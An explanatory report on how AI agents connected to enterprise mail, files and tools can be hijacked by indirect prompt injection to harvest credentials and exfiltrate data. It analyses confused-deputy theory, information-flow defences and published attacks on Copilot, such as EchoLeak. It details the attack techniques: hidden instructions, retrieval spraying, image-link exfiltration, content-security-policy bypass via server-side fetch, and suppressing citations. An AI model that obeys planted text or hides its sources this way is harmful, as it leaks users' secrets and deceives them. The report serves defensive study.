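# Credential Harvesting and Data Exfiltration through AI Agents Connected to Enterprise Systems

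## Connected agents, credentials and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, mail or code execution, to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, file stores, customer records and code so that employees can ask questions about the business and delegate routine work. An attacker who puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, may be able to make it search these systems for credentials and confidential documents and send them out. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key (a string that a program presents in place of a password), an access token or a one-time login code. Searching for credentials to steal is called credential harvesting, and transferring data out of the organisation is called data exfiltration.

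### One request through a workplace assistant

An assistant is an agent that mainly answers employees' questions. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft documents how Copilot handles a request, such as one to summarise a project. Copilot first looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's mail, chats and documents. It adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. After the model writes a response, Copilot can search again, run security and compliance checks and generate commands for the app before the employee sees the response, according to Microsoft's training material.

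This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model's training data contain nothing about last week's project meeting, so the software searches first and puts the results into the model's context, the text it uses to produce its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that the retrieved passages work by shifting the model's predictions of what text comes next. A hostile passage can therefore redirect the answer through the same mechanism that lets a useful passage make it more relevant. In the project example, a supplier's email and the employee's question reach the model in one prompt.

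Many agents choose a tool, read its output and then choose the next tool. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents run multi-step workflows with no human between the steps. A person does not always start the exchange, either. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT conversation can receive new messages from a Slack channel that the user has asked it to monitor, if the connection supports it.

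### Connectors and delegated permissions

A connector lets an agent read or act in another system, using permissions granted to it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT obtains those permissions. An administrator first enables the connector. The employee then signs in to the outside service, sees which permissions ("scopes") ChatGPT is requesting, such as reading files or a calendar, and agrees. The service issues a token under OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. OpenAI stores a longer-lived refresh token in encrypted form and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens as requests come up. The agent then acts with the employee's delegated permissions.

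OpenAI also offers a version in which one administrator signs in with privileged credentials for all employees. OpenAI then builds an encrypted index of the company's documents, copies their file permissions, refreshes both every hour, and uses the permissions to filter each employee's results. Employees don't need to do anything, but a single credential gives access to the whole collection.

Microsoft likewise limits Copilot to what the signed-in user may open. That is a real restriction, but it does not limit how much an ordinary employee may open, and it does not apply to every agent. *Data from AI Services*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, notes that companies may give agents access to data sources that the agents' users cannot reach directly.

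OpenAI keeps connector tokens out of the model's input, so planted instructions cannot extract them from the context. This protects only the connector's own tokens. If a colleague once pasted a database password into a chat, the connector treats it as ordinary text and sends it to the model with the rest of the message.

Developers once had to write a separate integration for each pairing of an AI application with an outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these integrations with a common standard, which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares to USB-C. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, and the agent's application calls them for the model. Each tool call is a short message. In the example that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July specification, the message names a tool called "search" and passes it the query "otters".

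Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Automated builds probably account for much of that, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users. The number of servers in the directory for Anthropic's own assistant is a more concrete measure, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts it at over 950.

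The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that MCP's usual arrangement, one client attached to many servers, creates its own security problems. It adds that agents' tasks can run for a long time, cross several systems and need further privileges along the way. An agent may therefore have access, in the same session, to a mailbox that any stranger can write to and a code repository full of keys. Administrators can now connect a service for a whole organisation, with access in place from an employee's first login, so some employees will probably not know what their agent can reach.

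### Where the credentials lie

Connected agents create a risk of credential theft largely because people copy credentials into the systems where they work instead of keeping them only in dedicated vaults. HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them* describes how this usually happens: people share logins in Slack while fixing faults, paste settings into Jira tickets, write passwords into Confluence setup pages and upload log files that contain them. Mailboxes receive one-time codes and password-reset links. Developers keep keys in source code, configuration files and environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts.

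GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that about 28% of the incidents it recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. Internal repositories were roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain a credential. GitGuardian also analysed the data stolen in Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack in which tampered software packages searched the machines that installed them. The data came from 6,943 machines and contained 33,185 distinct credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked. A working credential typically appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were shared servers that build and test software, so the Shai-Hulud 2 figures do not describe a typical employee's laptop.

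Credentials now also leak through agent configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid, and attributes this partly to setup guides with instructions to paste the key directly into the file. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in reporting large totals. The counts of valid credentials are much smaller and better indicate the danger.

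More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. An API key or access token also tends to work for anyone who has it, usually without a second authentication factor. In early 2026 GitGuardian found over 180 credentials in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation. Another gave full control of the server cluster on which a financial start-up ran its software. Attackers can use credentials like these to move from one system to another, which security specialists call lateral movement. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* notes that the next system may itself be an AI agent or a model service.

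### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions that override what a model's developer or user wanted. In the direct form, the attacker types these instructions to the model. Reddy and Gujral credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with separating two aims of such attacks: diverting the model to another task and making it reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may have no access to the agent plants instructions in content it will read, such as an email, document or ticket, and the agent follows them.

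In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model treats that sentence as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

SQL injection exploits the same weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes text, and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around untrusted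 text, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. They can also train the model to prioritise genuine instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't create a boundary that the software enforces. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges, and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

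If this argument is right, the model's own judgement cannot be relied on as the security boundary. The software around the model can still impose hard limits, for instance on where an agent may send mail. The argument is based on how current models work and does not include an estimate of how often attacks succeed. A well-trained model may ignore nearly all planted text.

### The first attacks

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They described attackers planting instructions in web pages and documents that a search later retrieves, emailing them directly to an assistant, or placing them in text that users copy and paste themselves. The paper lists credentials among the things an attacker could steal. They tried the attacks on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications built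 on GPT-4. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack was possible but gave little idea of how reliable it was.

*Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) describes how a web page open in the user's browser turned the assistant into a covert "Social Engineer" that sought personal information. The attack relied on coaxing the user into revealing that information, but within weeks researchers had found a route that did not require the user to reveal anything.

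Chat interfaces display Markdown, a plain-text notation, as formatted text. When the model's answer contains an image, the browser immediately fetches it from the address given. Planted instructions can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and has private text attached. The browser then sends that text to the server when it requests the image. Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently discovered this exfiltration channel in ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*.

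Rehberger found the same flaw in Bing Chat. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows that an attacker could use a comment or advertisement on a web page to steal a secret from elsewhere on the same page. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft said on 15 June that it had put a fix in place. The visible part of the fix was a content security policy (CSP), a web page's list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. After the fix, Rehberger's earlier tests no longer worked.

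OpenAI did not begin mitigating the leak until December 2023, when ChatGPT's web page started checking with an OpenAI server whether an image address was safe before loading it (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that small amounts of text still got through and that the iPhone app lacked the check at that point. Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM were among the other products that had the same weakness (Willison, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). In 2025, the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot again used an image to get data out.

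### Five stages and three roles

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that starts with the attacker's first input and ends when the attacker receives the data. For credential theft, it helps to include one more step, in which the attacker uses the stolen credentials.

| Stage | What happens | What can break the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | The agent reads text that the attacker wrote | Filters on incoming content |
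| Search | The agent queries connected systems | Narrow permissions |
| Collection | The credential or document enters the model's context | Removal of credentials from mail, files and tickets |
| Exit | The data leave through an exfiltration channel | A CSP, or approval of outgoing messages |
| Reuse | The attacker presents the credential to another system | Revocation, short lifetimes or a second factor |

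Rall and colleagues built a simple version of the chain from entry to exit. Their test agent could read web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background, and a user asked the agent to summarize the post (entry). The instructions directed the agent to look up a secret belonging to "Project Alpha" (search), take it from the results (collection) and request a web address containing it from a server the researchers controlled (exit). The agent used the same web tool to read the post and send the secret.

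Attackers can get malicious instructions to an agent in many ways. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes documents that an attacker tailors to surface in response to a particular query. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, found that ChatGPT could read and act on text that Microsoft Word hides from view. According to Nudge Security, AgentFlayer, an attack that researchers presented in 2025, needed a single document in Google Drive or OneDrive. The way the data leaves largely determines what the victim has to do. The attack is zero-click if an image that loads automatically carries the data out, since the victim only has to use the agent normally, and one-click if the victim must follow a link.

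Data gets out only if entry, search, collection and exit all succeed. If each stage worked 80% of the time, given success at the stages before, the data would get out in about 41% of attempts. An attacker can often send another email, however, which reduces the advantage this gives the defender.

Attackers can use planted text to hijack an agent, which then follows their instructions while working for its legitimate user. They can also steal the credentials behind a connector and query the connected system directly, without needing a language model. Attackers who run their own agent to search for data do not need injection. Published categories do not always separate these methods. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers any adversary who uses access to an agent on the victim's system to collect credentials from its tools. This could involve planted text or an intruder typing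 into the employee's own assistant. A model that never obeyed planted text would prevent the hijacking but not the credential theft or the intruder's use of the assistant.

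## Theory: why legitimate access can be turned to theft

### The confused deputy

An agent already has permission to read the file and send the message, so an attacker who hijacks it supplies only text and does not need to break an access control. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, the source of David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy".

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost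 its billing information.

Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. Banning certain file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy proposes using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, but they would have none to give for the billing file.

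With a workplace assistant, the same failure goes like this:

1. An employee connects the assistant to a mailbox and to the company's files. It can now read whatever the employee can.
2. An outsider emails planted instructions to the employee. Anyone may write to the mailbox, but the outsider cannot read the files.
3. The employee asks for a summary of the week's mail. The request and the outsider's text enter the same context.
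4. The model generates a call that searches the files for passwords, and the connector attaches the employee's token.
5. The file store checks the token, which is valid, and returns the results.
6. The model generates another call, which sends the results to the outsider.

The file store has no basis for blocking the search at step 5, because it cannot distinguish it from a search the employee wanted. The token shows whose rights are being used, but not who wrote the text that led to the search.

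*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike in Hardy's case, the doubt is less about whom the deputy serves than about what that person meant. The employee did ask the assistant to read the email. Capabilities are therefore only a partial remedy. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and proved that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Capabilities work when the attacker has to hand over a reference to the target, but they can fail when the attacker influences the deputy's choice without handing one over, which is roughly what happens when an email leads an assistant to look for passwords itself.

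Rajani and colleagues show that tracking where each value came from works better. David C recommends a blunt version of this idea, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. This would stop the attack at step 4, but it would also stop an employee from having the assistant answer a customer's email with a figure from an internal file.

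### Three conditions and the scope violation

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. People can check their own tools for these three conditions without knowing the theory above.

The trifecta extends the confused deputy problem to combinations of tools. Hardy's compiler was one badly designed program, whereas an employee can assemble the trifecta by adding harmless connectors one at a time. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes such a case. An attacker posed as a business partner and emailed a request for audit-related correspondence. The user only told the agent to check the mail and handle what was needed, and the agent used a separate mailing tool to send the data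 to the attacker. Neither tool was malicious, but the attacker knew which tools the user had installed, which an outsider often would not.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) expresses the requirements as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the harmful behaviour (T), the agent must have authority to act (A), a route out must exist (E), and an adversary must be able to receive or decode the result (R). The paper is about models with hidden malicious behaviour, but the formula applies equally well to planted text. It explicitly includes the authority to act and the receiver, which Willison's version leaves implicit.

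The security group Aim Labs proposed another concept, the "LLM scope violation", when it disclosed the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, defines it as instructions from an untrusted input making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the model to a "suid" program on Unix, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it.

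The trifecta describes a system before it runs, while a scope violation happens during a run, so a monitor could in principle watch for it. Ravia argues that narrow categories help defenders, as the term "stack overflow" helped engineers develop a specific protection against that type of memory error. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on Ravia's post, Willison (2025) doubts that a scope violation is more than ordinary prompt injection or needs its own name.

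Willison seems right about the mechanism. The term "scope violation" is useful only if someone can build a detector that tells an outsider's instruction from an employee's when both concern internal data. Such a detector needs a record of where each passage came from, which the model does not keep. Aim Labs had developed guardrails against scope violations, so it also had a commercial reason to define the category.

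### Secrets, labels and non-interference

Information-flow control supplies the missing record by labelling data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels track how sensitive data are, to keep them from reaching unauthorised people. Integrity labels track how trustworthy data are, to keep doubtful data from influencing actions that need reliable input.

The simplest scheme in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels every item as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several items takes the stricter label on each scale, so a summary of a stranger's email and an internal contract is both untrusted and secret. A finer scheme lists who may read each item. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws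 on both.

The strongest requirement one can state with such labels is non-interference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. If w is a history of commands, p(w) is the same history without the first group's commands, and out(w, u) is what user u sees after the system runs w, then out(w, u) must equal out(p(w), u) for every history w and every user u in the second group.

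For data theft, let s be the company's secrets, a the text that the attacker has planted and O whatever the attacker can observe. With all other inputs fixed, what the attacker observes must not vary with the secrets. Because language models produce their output partly at random, the comparison has to be between probabilities:

Pr(O = o | s, a) = Pr(O = o | s′, a), for every observation o, every planted text a and every pair of secrets s and s′.

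Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a property of this kind in *The LLMbda Calculus* for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. In their version, the one exception is that secrets may affect whether a program finishes.

An ordinary assistant breaks the rule easily. Imagine two mailboxes that are identical except that the password is "heron" in one and "plover" in the other. Both contain the same planted email, and the model obeys it one time in 20. The attacker's server receives "heron" with probability 0.05 from the first mailbox and 0 from the second, so the two sides of the equation differ. They would still differ if the model obeyed one time in 10,000. Training can reduce the difference, but non-interference requires it to be zero.

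The assistant also breaks the rule when it works as intended. If an employee has it send unpublished figures to the auditor, what the auditor sees depends on a secret, as it should. Costa and colleagues therefore consider full non-interference "too restrictive" for agents, since it would forbid almost any externally visible action once the agent might have read something secret. They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which requires that secret data not flow directly into an outgoing call but does not cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes.

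A program can leak a little information about a secret without sending the secret itself. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that sends a fixed message only if an account balance exceeds some threshold, so the message's arrival reveals that the balance is above it. One such answer is rarely useful, but the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to determine a six-digit code. Garby and colleagues found that in CaMeL, a system that enforces such labels, a retry loop outside the tracked part of the program would let an attacker collect a whole secret this way.

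Labels are also hard to keep precise. A model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious system has to treat every output as influenced by every input. Soon every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion."

### How small chances add up

Non-interference either holds or fails, but a company will also want to know how likely a theft is. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the stages of an attack chain combine. In the model, an exposure is one request that could cause an assistant to retrieve the planted message.

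| Stage | Chance, given the stages before | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant retrieves the planted message | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The model obeys it | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| The search finds a secret | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| An exfiltration channel is open | 0.5 | 0.003 |

Each exposure has a 0.3% chance of leading to a theft. If exposures are independent, the chance of at least one theft in 1,000 exposures is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance passes 50% at 231 exposures, which a large company could reach in a morning.

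The model also helps to explain why Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure. Such a filter would cut the chance of a theft to 0.00015 per exposure and about 14% over 1,000 exposures, but the chance would rise to 78% over 10,000 exposures.

Independence is the weakest assumption here. Suppose the figure of 0.05 means that one planted message in 20 works every time on a given model and the others never do. An attacker who plants one untested message and exposes 1,000 requests to it then has about a 5% chance of stealing anything, instead of 95%. The average is still three thefts per 1,000 exposures, but they all come from the few messages that work. Likewise, if half of all companies have an open channel and the other half have none, an attacker can't get data out of the second half, however many emails they send.

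Attackers who can practise gain from the same correlation. They can subscribe to the assistant themselves and test messages in private. If one message in 20 works, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and the victim sees none of the failures. With a message that always works, the chance of theft per exposure rises from 0.003 to 0.06, and about 50 exposures give a 95% chance of theft. The attackers can then reuse the message against other companies that run the same model.

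Automated attackers already search in this way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a system OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its own models, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their messages, and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. This helps against attackers who practise on the live target, but not against those who rehearse in private.

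### Removing one condition

If any factor in the product is zero, the product is zero, however skilled the attacker. Willison therefore argues that the only reliable way to prevent these attacks is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the easiest to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An email assistant could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by running in a test environment with no real data, or by sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Reading only trusted mail misses new customers, and an assistant in a test environment can't manage a real inbox. Restricting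 what the assistant sends preserves most of its usefulness, which supports Willison's preference.

It is hard to be sure, however, that a route for data to leave has been closed. Besides email and web requests, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists search queries, domain name lookups, shell commands, remote addresses that an app loads automatically and information hidden in ordinary-looking output. Anthropic had limited the web tool in its Claude assistant to addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, so that the model could not put a secret in an address it made up. Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could offer a choice of links, and the agent's route through them spelled out personal details, as Willison reported in July 2026. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.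 Paul's attack leaked data through the agent's choices, much as the message about the account balance does.

The boundaries of the other two conditions are also unclear. Internal files contain text from outsiders, such as customer tickets and supplier contracts. An agent with memory could save planted text during a session without private data and retrieve it in a later session with private data, so a rule that counts properties within one session may miss the combination.

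Meta allows all three properties if a person supervises. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt how well that supervision works. In a study of 1,053 paid testers using Anthropic's coding agent, researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and only about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts did. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but human approval clearly does not reliably block dangerous actions.

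How much usefulness an agent loses under strict rules depends on the task. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the right actions are the same whatever the data contain from tasks in which the agent must look at the data to know what to do. An agent can forward the three latest emails to a colleague without its planning model ever reading them. To complete today's items on a to-do list, it has to read the list and act on it, so untrusted text legitimately influences its actions. Strict rules reduce usefulness most on this second kind of task, which is much of what makes agents attractive. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks.

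OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests, reflects the same trade-off. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people at elevated risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined thief. Blocking outgoing requests also does not prevent the injection itself, so planted text can still make an answer wrong.

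### Whether the remaining risk can be acceptable

Willison argues that security cannot rely on an engineer's margin of safety, because an attacker will go looking for the 1% of cases that get through. He was replying to a September 2025 argument in The Economist, which cited Victorian engineers who built in a wide margin because they could not trust their iron. Applied to agents, this approach would mean training the models better, adding several checks and accepting the remaining risk, as companies already do with employees who fall for fraudulent emails.

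Anthropic has published the best evidence for the optimistic view. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents on 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Three Claude models ran in "auto mode", in which one check scans incoming content and another reviews the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of them. With auto mode off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, so most of the protection apparently came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with its own automatic review on and 19.03% with it off.

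These rates are far lower than the toy model assumes, but the true rate may still be above zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and at 0.4% at least one theft in 1,000 attempts would be almost certain. If each scenario tends to work either every time or never, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the upper limit closer to 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the results are weak evidence of how an attacker who practises on the current model would fare.

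Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had a working attack on auto mode itself. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that it succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are enough to show that an attack works but not how often. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model ran code without recognising what the code would do, rather than following planted instructions. The 720 attempts therefore did not measure this weakness, though an attacker could use it to steal the same data.

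The case for layered defenses also depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 5% of planted messages and a separate check misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get through. If the wording that misleads the model also gets past the check, up to 5% could get through.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach. A company might tolerate three leaked sets of meeting notes a year but not one leaked administrator key. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic states that its auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

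Willison would like to see more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. The most informative test would let outside attackers study the exact version in use, rehearse as often as they liked and report their success rate by number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, testers need about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. If well-resourced attackers kept failing at that scale, better models and layered checks might be enough for most data. One reusable message that worked across many companies would be a strong argument for removing a condition, even if the average success rate were tiny. Figures from live systems would also help if companies counted exposures as well as thefts. Anyone arguing for removing a condition also needs to measure how much ordinary work agents can still finish without it.

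## Demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Between January 2025 and August 2026, security researchers reported to Microsoft at least five ways of making Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's data to an outsider. Microsoft has blocked all five. The researchers published them in three batches, named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Because the attacks all targeted the same product, readers can compare what each fix changed with what the next attack still relied on.

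Only a company's employees can sign in to its Copilot, so each of these attacks began with an email or a link sent to an employee.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the start-up Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the answer carried company data to the attacker's server.

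The email first had to pass a classifier, a model that scans incoming text for planted instructions. Microsoft calls such attacks cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the employee who received it and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this failure to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. The problem probably goes deeper, because employees often get emails asking them to gather documents, and a classifier strict enough to stop this one would also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

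Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Many search systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. They then return the passages nearest to the question, so an email about one subject comes up only for questions about that subject. Aim Labs wrote a long email that the search system would split into pieces, and gave each piece a different workplace subject, such as staff onboarding or leave. As a result, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

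The researchers had also considered a subtler method, altering a text's characters to shift its embedding while keeping it readable to a language model. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. They could not plan such copies in advance because they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, but the crude method worked without them.

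The planted instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in its context and put it into a web address. The item could come from earlier in the chat, a file or message Copilot had just fetched, or details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker did not get the whole mailbox. The available data depended largely on what the employee had been asking about, so a password in an old Teams message was at risk only if Copilot had retrieved that message.

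Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email itself, so the data had to leave through its answer. Microsoft removed links to outside websites from answers, but the filter recognised only one of Markdown's notations for links. Aim Labs used another notation to build an attack that needed one click from the user. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click, but the content security policy blocked the request because the attacker's domain was not on its list of allowed domains.

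The policy's list of allowed domains had more than two dozen entries, most of them Microsoft's own. Aim Labs searched them for a service that would request an outside address on a visitor's behalf. The provider's server makes such a request, called a server-side fetch, so the policy, which governs only browsers, does not apply to it. A SharePoint service worked, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the secret.

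Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, and a citation of the email might have alerted the employee. The email included an instruction not to cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, a delay that The Decoder criticised in its headline, *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April 2025 and the full fix, on Microsoft's servers, to May. Microsoft published the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and told customers that they did not need to do anything. It also said that no customers had been affected. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

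Reddy and Gujral describe some of the changes. Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, which closes a particular gap. Microsoft also reportedly gave companies a way to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This removes exposure to untrusted content, one of Willison's three conditions.

Researchers disagree about how new the attack was. Willison called it an extended variant of a theft that had already worked against a dozen products. Zenity Labs, a rival research group, wrote that the research community had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months. Ravia counters that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile document or tightly limited what could leak. Overcoming those restrictions seems to be the real advance. Reddy and Gujral go further, describing EchoLeak as the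 first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use. That description is too strong, because only EchoLeak's discoverers are known to have carried out the attack.

### What a zero-click attack needs from the victim

Even a zero-click attack requires the victim to use the agent. According to Reddy and Gujral, EchoLeak works only if the employee has Copilot switched on and asks it something at least occasionally, and if the attacker's email gets past the company's ordinary spam filters. The employee's question must also be close enough to the planted text for Copilot to retrieve that text, and the context must contain something worth stealing.

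Employees do not have to be careless for these attacks to work. Asking Copilot to summarise recent mail is a normal use of the product, and the employee need not open the malicious email. Training employees to spot suspicious messages therefore does not help. Those who use Copilot most are the most exposed.

The attacker does give up control over when Copilot reads the planted email, which might happen within the hour or never. This hardly matters if the target is a merger document, but a login code that expires in ten minutes will usually be useless by the time Copilot reads the email, so an attack that starts with a click suits such codes better.

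### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published an attack of this kind. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses in Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through an employee's mail, meetings and files. According to TechRadar, Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability that allowed the attack (CVE-2026-42824) earlier that month.

The employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. A web link can carry a search query in a part of the address called a parameter, so that the page opens with the search already filled in. Copilot treated the text in this parameter as a request and carried it out at once, so the attacker could write the employee's request without the employee typing anything. Tools that check links for dangerous destinations had no basis for flagging this one, because it led to Microsoft.

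EchoLeak entered through an outsider's email, which a system can label as untrusted. In this attack, the outsider's text came through a link and arrived where the employee's own words normally go, so labels would have helped only if the system also marked text from links as untrusted.

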